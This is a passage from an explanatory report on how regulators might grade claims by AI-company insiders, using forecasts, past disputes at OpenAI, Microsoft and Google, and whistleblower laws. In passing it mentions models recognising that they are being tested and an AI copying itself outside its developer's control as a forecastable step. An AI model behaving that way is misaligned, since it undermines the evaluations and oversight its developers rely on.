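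These replies are good corroboration of Coxon's claim about beliefs. Hubinger and Marks are the best available witnesses to their own beliefs, which they know independently of Coxon, so the claim can get a 1 for some senior staff at Anthropic. Their replies are weaker evidence of what everyone else in the industry thinks.

But the replies don't by themselves show that the beliefs are true. Even if every doctor in a hospital believes a drug works, it still takes a trial to find out whether it does. A reader who respects Hubinger's expertise could reasonably raise their estimate of the danger somewhat, but they shouldn't raise it again for Marks and again for Coxon as though each had measured the danger separately.

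Hubinger and Coxon also gave different deadlines. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. Someone could believe in a 10% risk by 2036 and almost none by 2030. Press coverage quickly blurred the difference. Axios wrote in its introduction that all three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade", and paddo's summary gave Hubinger's figure the same deadline. On PBS, the presenter seemed to attribute the 10% estimate to Coxon.

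Hubinger also said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is "not clearly on track" to have one. A regulator could do more with this claim, which is mostly a statement of fact about his own field of work and doesn't flatter his employer. Marks described what plan there is, which is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors. Since the two are colleagues and Marks may have read Hubinger's reply first, a strict grader would stop at F2. Internal planning documents could raise the grade to F1.

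Paraphrasing can change the meaning of even a clear statement. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* turned "not clearly on track" into a claim that Anthropic "is not on a path" to finding a plan. The same article carefully described the 10% figure as a personal estimate, not a measurement.

In their replies, neither Hubinger nor Marks endorsed the charge of irresponsibility. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Marks called the thread "very worth reading" and explained that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals would be less careful. Marks's explanation supports Coxon's description of a race but doesn't settle whether joining it is irresponsible.

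### What the companies said

According to paddo, OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, and Anthropic told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That statement doesn't contradict anything Coxon said, since a company's safeguards could be the best in the industry and still not be good enough.

On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reports. The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying "We need to slow down". But Amodei and Coxon disagreed about the remedy. Calcalist's *'Gambling with our lives'* reported Coxon as saying that stopping a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Amodei wrote that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training".

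Amodei's agreement is further evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but it isn't clearly an admission against interest. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say that AI companies talk about doom to make their models sound powerful and to attract rules that would favour them. This criticism applies less to Coxon, because he gave up his Anthropic shares. Ramkumar said Coxon no longer had "skin in the game", but Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI.

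### Scoring forecasts

A good record of factual reports doesn't make someone a good forecaster. An engineer might report every cancelled test accurately and still be bad at predicting what AI will do in 2030. To give a source a letter grade for forecasting, a grader needs a separate list of the source's predictions, each with a probability and a deadline that has already passed.

The usual way to mark such a list is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For each prediction, take the probability the forecaster gave and subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. Square the result, then average the squares over all the predictions:

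Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who answers 0.50 to everything scores 0.25. In this invented example, an insider and an outsider make the same three predictions about an AI company.

| Prediction | Insider | Outsider | Did it happen? | Insider's penalty | Outsider's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
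| It releases a new model by June | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| It runs the promised safety test first | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Its AI builds a successor without human help by December | 0.80 | 0.20 | No | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.22** | **0.07** |

The insider did better on the company's plans and much worse on the technology, and ended up barely ahead of someone who said 0.50 every time. Three predictions are far too few to judge anyone, because one event can decide the result. Squaring the error also penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the insider had said 0.50 on the last prediction instead of 0.80, the penalty would have been 0.25 instead of 0.64.

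The Brier score is of little use for the most important forecast in Hubinger's reply, the chance of human extinction within the decade. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance gets a penalty of 0.01, and one who gave it 1% gets 0.0001. That difference is tiny, although the two estimates would justify very different policies. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. An insider who expects catastrophe can still build a record by predicting the steps that would come before it, such as an AI system copying itself outside its developer's control by a given date.

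Many insiders' forecasts are worded so that they can't be scored. In an essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation. If that hasn't happened after two years, the forecast still won't have been proven wrong, because he wrote only that it "may" happen. Had he given a probability, the forecast could be scored.

### The records of Amodei and Kokotajlo

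In March 2025 Amodei also made a forecast precise enough to test, predicting that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that he later said this had happened at Anthropic but not overall. The article still judges the prediction clearly wrong, mainly because he overestimated how quickly other companies would adopt the tools.

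If Amodei is right about Anthropic, his position helped him predict what would happen at his own company but misled him about other companies. Anthropic's programmers had early access to the models and strong reasons to use them. But the evidence that the forecast came true at Anthropic is his own statement, so a grader would want figures from the company's code before counting it as a success.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has published much longer forecasts. His *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, is a year-by-year story that anticipated models reasoning step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips. All three came about, which is impressive for a forecast written more than a year before ChatGPT. But he wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so although it is evidence of his judgement, it is not evidence that working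 at an AI company improves forecasts.

In April 2025, a year after leaving OpenAI, he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In early 2026, the group reviewed its forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on track. The forecasters were grading their own work, and someone else might have chosen different measures or judged the descriptive predictions more harshly.

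A scenario also follows a single path without giving a probability for each event, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. On this record, a grader might give Kokotajlo a B for predicting what AI will be able to do and a C for predicting when it will be able to do it.

### Staff and outside forecasters

Insiders can seem to expect much faster progress than outsiders when the two groups have answered different questions. Suppose most of a company's staff expect AI to make a major scientific discovery by 2030, while most outside forecasters don't expect it to outperform professionals in nearly every office job until 2045. The first milestone is much less demanding than the second, so the same person could consistently hold both views.

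The survey dates matter too. If the staff answered several months after the forecasters, they may have been reacting to progress that the forecasters hadn't seen.

Suppose instead that both groups answered the same question in the same week and still disagreed. If they agreed about what AI can do now, they probably differed in how they expect it to develop. Their disagreement wouldn't show which group was right, and a regulator couldn't score answers about 2030 until then.

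### Does working at an AI company improve forecasts?

Insiders see developments earlier than the public does. Nolan reports that OpenAI told reporters on 8 September that it had begun training on 28 August a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Staff who worked on it had known for at least 11 days, and they will see its results before anyone else. Coxon told Axios that models knowing they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", although outsiders may think of it as science fiction. Axios' reporters had spoken to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened. The reporters thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models, but they called the warnings impossible to validate.

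This advantage should shrink as the forecast period gets longer. Seeing a model three months before the public does helps an insider predict what AI will do next spring, but it helps very little in predicting 2036. The outcome then will depend on models nobody has designed yet, and on governments and competitors whose plans the insider can't see.

People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply for jobs building it. Coxon moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety seriously. Marks said that senior staff worry most, which may be because they know more, or because the most convinced people joined first and rose furthest. If staff joined because they already held these beliefs, they could agree almost unanimously without having learned anything from their work.

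People inside a company also absorb one another's assumptions. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. A forecast that assumes a rival is close behind will be wrong if the rival isn't, no matter how many colleagues share it.

People outside these companies also fear extinction. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. That rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Unlike Hubinger's figure, these had no ten-year deadline, so his is more alarming than the comparison implies. Still, the survey suggests that people can take the risk seriously without seeing the latest unreleased models.

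Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Failed forecasts like this one are a useful warning, but a remembered anecdote is weak evidence about insiders in general. Critics and admirers both tend to remember the forecasts that support their view.

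A fair test would put the same dated questions to employees and outside forecasters, keep the answers sealed until the deadlines passed, and compare the Brier scores. The questions should cover both the employees' own companies and the whole industry, since Amodei's forecast about code suggests that insiders could do well on one and badly on the other. Without such results, a regulator has more reason to trust an insider's forecast about what their company will do in the next few months than one about what AI will do to the world in ten years.

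## What do past disputes between insiders and AI companies show?

Past disputes suggest that insiders are easiest to believe when they describe a document that someone else can obtain. Five disputes, four of them about OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, show how grades might have changed as evidence came in. All the grades are illustrative, and those for the day of each dispute use only what an outsider could have known then. Insiders start at F and companies at C, as explained earlier.

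### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper, who had seen the agreement, as saying that it lasted for life and that even admitting it existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

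Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's paperwork. In a June statement reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he said the paperwork and his exchanges with the company had made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He valued it at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

The day after Piper's story, Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He accepted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

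On 17 May, the claim that the agreement threatened people's equity would have rated an F2. It would have been an F because most readers had no way to judge the former employees' reliability, and a 2 because a reporter had read the document. Altman's reply, an admission against his own interest, raised the 2 to a 1 within a day.

The former employees had accused OpenAI of threatening to take their equity. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never used the clause did not address that accusation, because a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. A reader who saw only a headline such as Getahun's, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, might not notice that both sides agreed the clause existed.

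Accounts differed on what Altman knew. He was the best witness to that but also had the most to lose, so C3 seems a fair grade for his account as of 18 May. Days later, Vox obtained more documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman had signed some of the papers containing the equity provisions, as had the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and the former head of personnel, Diane Yoon. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had reportedly signed the non-disclosure agreement.

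Altman's signature is only weak evidence that he knew about the clause, because busy executives also sign long documents they haven't read. If an executive who knew had a 0.95 chance of signing and one who didn't had a 0.50 chance, the signature would raise the probability that Altman knew from 0.50 to only 0.66. The word "this" in his statement is also ambiguous. He may have known that the clause existed without knowing that staff were using it to put pressure on people who were leaving. Gizmodo reported that some of them had only a week to decide. His statement now looks like a C4, doubtful but not disproved.

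It is also uncertain how much the agreements silenced people. Beth Barnes, who signed one and later worked at the evaluation group METR, wrote that the risk of losing money had never affected her decisions, as far as she could recall. She thought confidentiality agreements and informal pressure from the companies did more to discourage criticism. Another former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, kept quiet even after OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism, because the rule against mentioning the ban still seemed to apply. Schlatter had to email the company for permission to say that the ban had existed. The claim that the clause existed therefore gets a 1, while the claim that it is why former employees stayed quiet gets perhaps a 3.

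OpenAI's remedy also needed careful reading. Its memo to former employees said the company had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so. Some of the emails said that OpenAI was "releasing" the person from the ban, but others said only that it "does not intend to enforce" it, which leaves the contract in place. thezvi also relays a CNBC report that, in at least two sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares while current employees could sell up to $10 million. A company could therefore keep its promise never to cancel equity and still make it hard to sell.

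One confirmed claim can raise Kokotajlo's reliability grade a little. It is a short record, but it meets the Army's criterion for a C, "some valid information in the past". His forecasts need a separate reliability grade.

### The pledge of 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team, and both left the company in May 2024.

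When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". He didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do, but gave no figures.

On that day, the complaint about compute was an F3. Leike ran the team and would have known when it couldn't run an experiment. But nearly every AI researcher wants more chips, so a reader couldn't tell from his complaint whether the team had received 19% of the company's compute or 1%. The remark about shiny products was an F6, because people disagree about how much attention safety should get. Goldman (2024) reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was folding its work into other research.

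Four days later, Fortune (2024) reported a stronger claim from half a dozen other sources familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20%. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processors (the chips used to train and run AI models), even though the team's total use never came close to that share. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz, which followed up the story.

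All six sources were anonymous and knew about the same small team. Some may have seen the refusals themselves, and others may have heard about them at a team meeting. The claim was specific and fitted Leike's complaint, so an F2 was reasonable. A 1 would have required confidence that at least two sources knew about the refusals independently.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, then said under his own name that OpenAI had used the commitment to recruit people and had broken it. He may not be a seventh source, since he could have been one of Fortune's six.

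Aschenbrenner also had a reason to resent OpenAI, which had fired him, officially for leaking information. He said the document contained nothing confidential, and that OpenAI had told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't sent the board a memo about weak security. More than a week later, thezvi had seen no denial. But Aschenbrenner's account of the compute pledge matches that of Leike, who chose to leave, so resentment is a poor explanation for the claim.

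The wording of the pledge is a bigger problem. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. On the second reading, the team would have been due only about 4% by May 2024, ten months after the announcement, so OpenAI could have been on schedule even though the team was far short of 20%.

Once OpenAI dissolved the team, it could no longer give that team the promised 20% of compute, however the promise is interpreted. The company could argue that it spent the rest of the promised compute on similar research elsewhere. Records of which projects used its chips would settle that question better than the accounts of any number of former employees.

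Testimony in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI added only a little evidence. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team called AGI Readiness, testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. She left after it decided to dissolve her team too, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Her testimony supports Leike's general complaint, but in the newspaper's account she gave no figures for the superalignment team's compute.

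According to the same account, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the superalignment team, but the company had already done so that May. She may have misremembered, or the reporter may have conflated two events. A vetter would check the transcript before holding the mistake against her. Campbell seems to have been a fairly balanced witness. Although Musk's lawyers had called her, she said that his AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to Sarkari Forms, a website that appears to have copied a Business Insider report.

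### GPT-4 in India

Kokotajlo made another accusation in June 2024, about something he hadn't seen. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He "was told" that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. He also said that when the board learned of the tests, through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

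Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Unlike Altman's reply about the exit agreements, Shaw's denial contradicted the central fact of the accusation.

Part of Kokotajlo's story was already public. Mollman (2023) had described how a user in India ran into a badly behaved Microsoft chatbot called Sydney in November 2022. Semafor had also criticized Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot there. So the existence of the tests was a 1, but anyone who read the news could have known about them. Kokotajlo's knowledge of the tests was therefore no evidence that he had good information about which model Microsoft had used or who had approved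 it.

On those two points, Kokotajlo's claim was an F3 and Microsoft's denial was a C3. Many careful readers would have leaned towards Microsoft that day because it could look up which model it had tested. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and some of them only "believed" that the model was GPT-4.

Yet Microsoft's statements weren't entirely consistent. In an account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the joint board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. Shaw instead credited a "predecessor" of the board. The body may have changed its name or its members. But Microsoft didn't say in either statement whether a review took place before the tests in India, which was Kokotajlo's point. The policy also called for a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", so Microsoft could have argued that a small trial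 was neither.

Later reporting has supported Kokotajlo's account. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders' accounts of Altman's brief removal in 2023. According to that summary, Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval, and Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board of directors. Helen Toner, then a director, also found that Altman had told the board the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

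This makes Kokotajlo's claim probably true. A cautious grader would stop at a 2, because Hagey's sources may have heard about the tests from the same OpenAI employees who told Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo earned a C from the exit agreements, so the claim becomes a C2. Microsoft's denial falls to a C4. Kokotajlo's further claim, that the safety board did nothing, should stay at a 3 because the summary of Hagey's account doesn't cover it.

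### Was GPT-4 Turbo the same story?

Most of the sworn testimony from the 2026 trial that sounds like proof of the India claim concerns a different model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* notes that she was speaking under threat of perjury.

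Former director Tasha McCauley gave a similar account in a recorded deposition and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to Slashdot's summary, *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, she said Altman misled others about whether the model needed an internal safety review before launch. Sarkari Forms adds that the launch was in India.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a year after the Indian user met Sydney. There may have been two disputed launches in India, or someone may have merged two stories while retelling them. Until a transcript shows which happened, McCauley's testimony shouldn't count as confirmation of what Kokotajlo said about GPT-4.

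Murati's testimony is the closest match in these disputes to the skipped-test example. It is good evidence that Altman told her the review was unnecessary, because she was under oath and had heard it from him directly. But it doesn't show that the review was skipped. If Murati checked with the lawyers and found that Altman was wrong, the review might still have gone ahead. McCauley may have learned about the episode from Murati, in which case their accounts count as one source.

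Another witness, the law professor David Schizer, said that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and then lied about it. Schizer was an expert on how nonprofits should behave, and Musk's lawyers had hired him at $1,500 an hour. They asked him to assume that their version of events was true, so his answer adds no evidence that the review didn't happen.

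OpenAI won the case when the judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had sued too late. A court can reject a late lawsuit whether or not the witnesses told the truth, so the outcome doesn't show that Murati or McCauley lied.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

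Blake Lemoine had better access to the chatbot he described than Kokotajlo had to the tests in India, but his claim has held up much less well. Lemoine was a Google engineer whose job included testing LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, for discriminatory language. In June 2022 he told the Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. He also published long extracts from his conversations with it.

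Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him the evidence didn't support them. It put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him the following month.

Google and Lemoine agreed about nearly everything he had observed. Google didn't dispute that he had worked with LaMDA or that the chatbot had told him it had feelings. A grader could have given an F2 to "LaMDA said this to me" on the first day. They disagreed about what the chatbot's words meant, and his access gave him little advantage on that question over anyone who read the transcript.

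Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA were weak evidence that it was sentient, because a chatbot trained on human writing can write movingly about feelings whether or not it has them. Lemoine also asked leading questions. For example, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, then asked whether that was true. If LaMDA would probably have agreed whether or not it was sentient, its agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

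For the claim that LaMDA was sentient, an F6 fit better than a 5 and still does, because the public saw little of Google's review and there was no agreed test for sentience. A grader who trusted the review could still call the claim improbable and give it a 5. Google's narrower statement, that the evidence didn't support Lemoine, deserves a C2 because readers could see how little the transcript proved.

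### David Robinson's resignation

The most recent dispute has only just begun. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

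Both statements could be true. A company might strengthen its controls because its culture had broken down, and "when necessary" leaves OpenAI to decide when that is. "Broken" is a judgement with no agreed standard, so that claim gets an F6. The claim that OpenAI slows down when necessary gets a C6 for the same reason.

Having led the writing of safety reports, Robinson was well placed to know what the testers found and how the wording changed before publication. A regulator could ask Robinson for one example of a result that someone removed or softened, with the date and the name of the model, and then ask OpenAI for the drafts. If Robinson could give one, the dispute would be about a document, as the one over the exit agreements was. If not, "broken" would remain an experienced person's opinion, worth hearing but hard to check.

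### Which claims held up?

The claims that gained support were all about specific facts or events: a contract clause, a chip shortage, and a test in one country. The claims that stayed at 6 were about what such things meant, such as whether a chatbot had feelings or a company's culture was broken. This difference is partly built into the scale, but it still gives insiders a practical reason to report specific facts first and their interpretations later.

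Documents also made disputes much quicker to resolve. The dispute over the exit agreements was mostly settled within a week because Piper had the papers. The argument over India has run for more than two years, although a record of which model Microsoft was using in November 2022 could presumably resolve it quickly.

An insider's access matters when it is access to the fact in dispute. Lemoine had talked to LaMDA himself, while Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had said about Bing, yet later reporting supports Kokotajlo's claim and not Lemoine's. Many people at the two companies could have known which model Microsoft was testing, and colleagues could have relayed this to Kokotajlo accurately, but nobody at Google had a way to look up whether LaMDA was sentient.

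Motives were little help in telling good claims from bad ones. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his wealth and Aschenbrenner had lost his job, but they made compatible criticisms of the same company. Lemoine, who also lost his job, was probably sincere too.

The companies' replies are harder to interpret. Altman's concession about the exit agreements was the most useful because it settled the main fact. Microsoft's flat denial probably seemed the most convincing to many readers at the time, but it looks less credible now. This shows why a grader should reassess a denial when new evidence arrives, though one such case is no reason to distrust every flat denial.

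Every insider's letter grade began at F, and only Kokotajlo's has changed, so nearly all the useful information was in the number grades and the notes about who had seen what.

These disputes don't establish how often AI insiders are right. Three of the five went the insider's way, and nobody can yet judge the other two. The insiders' success rate is 60% if those two are counted as failures and 100% if they are left out. Even if these were five cases drawn at random, and the other two insiders had been wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

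These disputes aren't a random sample. They are well known partly because they involved famous companies and striking accusations. The three from 2024 are also closer to one large case than to three separate ones, because Kokotajlo is a source in two of them and all three came out within a few weeks, when former OpenAI employees were encouraging one another to speak.

No insider in these disputes was plainly refuted, probably because of the same selection. If an employee accuses a company of skipping a test and the company shows a reporter a dated log, the reporter may well drop the story, and nobody else will hear of it. An accurate count would have to include those accusations, as well as the true ones that never reached a reporter because the employee signed an exit agreement.

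| Statement | Made by | Grade then | Grade now | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who left without signing could lose vested equity | Former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo | F2 | C1 for Kokotajlo, F1 for the others | Altman conceded the clause existed, and Vox published documents |
| "i did not know this was happening" | Altman | C3 | C4 | His signature was reportedly on some of the documents |
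| The superalignment team sometimes struggled for compute | Leike | F3 | F2 | Several people described refused requests |
| OpenAI never gave the team 20% of its compute | Fortune's unnamed sources | F2 | F2 | Aschenbrenner agreed, but may be one of the sources, and the terms are unclear |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Kokotajlo, second-hand | F3 | C2 | Hagey's reporting supports it |
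| The tests in India used no OpenAI model | Microsoft | C3 | C4 | Hagey's reporting contradicts it |
| LaMDA was sentient | Lemoine | F6 | F6 | There is still no agreed test |
| The evidence did not support Lemoine's claim | Google | C2 | C2 | Nothing |
| OpenAI's culture is "broken" | Robinson | F6 | F6 | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI slows down when necessary | OpenAI | C6 | C6 | Nothing yet |

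## Who could vet AI insiders, and with what access?

Nobody who grades AI insiders today has everything the job requires. A grader needs to question both the source and the company, see the company's documents, and keep a record of what each source has said over the years. The table compares seven possible graders. Its entries are judgements based on the powers such bodies usually have in the United States.

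| Grader | Question the source | See company documents | Question the company | Keep a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Yes, and can promise confidentiality | Only leaks and court exhibits | Yes, but it can decline to answer | Yes, but rival outlets don't share theirs |
| Legislators | Yes, in private or at a hearing | If a committee issues a subpoena | Yes, under oath | Poorly, because members and staff change |
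| Regulators | Yes | By subpoena, within their remit | Yes, sometimes under oath | Yes |
| Government AI institutes | If the source comes forward | What the company agrees to share | Yes, informally | Yes |
| Courts | If one side calls the source as a witness | Those the two sides have to exchange | Yes, under oath | No, the work ends with the case |
| Outside auditors | If the company makes the person available | What the contract allows | Yes | While the contract lasts |
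| Intelligence agencies | Yes abroad, but the law restricts them at home | Secretly, if at all | Rarely | Yes, as a matter of routine |

A regulator with subpoena power comes closest to being able to vet an AI insider. California's attorney general could interview an employee, demand the test logs, and then ask the company to respond to the employee's account. But LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the attorney general needs access to specialist expertise to evaluate whistleblower reports. A government AI institute has specialists but usually sees only what companies choose to show it, so the two would work better together than alone.

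Legislators may act on an insider's claims before anyone has graded them. In September 2026 senators were working on an AI safety bill motivated largely by Jacob Coxon's resignation, according to people LaCasse cites in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That summer's break-ins probably influenced the senators too, but Coxon's central accusation, that neither company was acting responsibly, was an F6. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, said it couldn't take up a bill until after the election, which left time to ask Coxon who had told him what.

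### Legal channels in late 2026

Insiders are more likely to talk to a grader if the law protects them. The table compares two channels open now with one that Congress has considered.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower tool | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Open since November 2025 | A bill |
| **Who may report** | Any employee for violations of law, but only "covered employees" for catastrophic risks | Anyone with a professional link to an AI provider | Current and former employees, and contractors |
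| **What is covered** | Violations of law, including SB 53, and dangers from catastrophic risks | Violations of the EU's AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, and substantial and specific dangers |
| **Who receives the report** | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power to act | The EU's AI Office | Congress, the US attorney general, regulators, police, or someone at the company with power to act |
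| **Must anyone check it?** | No clear duty | No published guarantee | No |

*California SB 53* (2025) lets any employee report a violation of the law to the attorney general. If the company in the skipped-test example is a large developer and promised the test in its safety framework, skipping it is a violation the employee can report. If the company made the promise only in a blog post, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic danger.

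SB 53 protects only covered employees who report such a danger. Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI points out that this definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

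The law also does little to ensure that an official reads what an insider sends. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it gets from companies, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the covered employees' reports that the attorney general's office has reviewed, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to review any. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline is a little better because, according to LawAI, the office must refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation.

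Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. They need only show that their report contributed to the company's action against them, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial amount for a large developer. SB 53 also doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing, and it may not apply to many companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer.

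The EU's tool is better suited to vetting. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. That could help with a common problem on company hotlines, where most anonymous reporters never return to answer questions. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the intended users. Anyone without a professional link has to use a separate channel and give their name, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

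For its first eight months, the European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act offered employees confidentiality but no legal protection if they broke a non-disclosure agreement by using it. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning about this and its statement that protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive would begin on 2 August 2026. The directive is European law, so it may not help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

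The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025 and had seen no further action as of June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. That month Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). A broader draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also covers whistleblowers. All three were still proposals in August.

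The federal bill would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. It isn't clear that existing law would have protected that person.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 in the case of the skipped test, though. It covers violations of federal law but not state law, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. An employee who reported that the company had broken its framework would therefore have to show that this created a danger. The bill also applies only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, and a company could call almost any response appropriate. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove both limits.

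Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects staff at an independent testing group that works with an AI company, though they may be the first to notice that the company has published only its favourable results. A 2002 US law on corporate fraud had a similar gap. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law. Many of those employees lost because they worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company that owned it.

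Neither one explicitly protects an insider who goes to the press. Someone who wants protection has to take the claim to officials or the company, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. The public may therefore hear mainly from insiders who can take the risk, such as those with savings or another job.

### What companies offer their own staff

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

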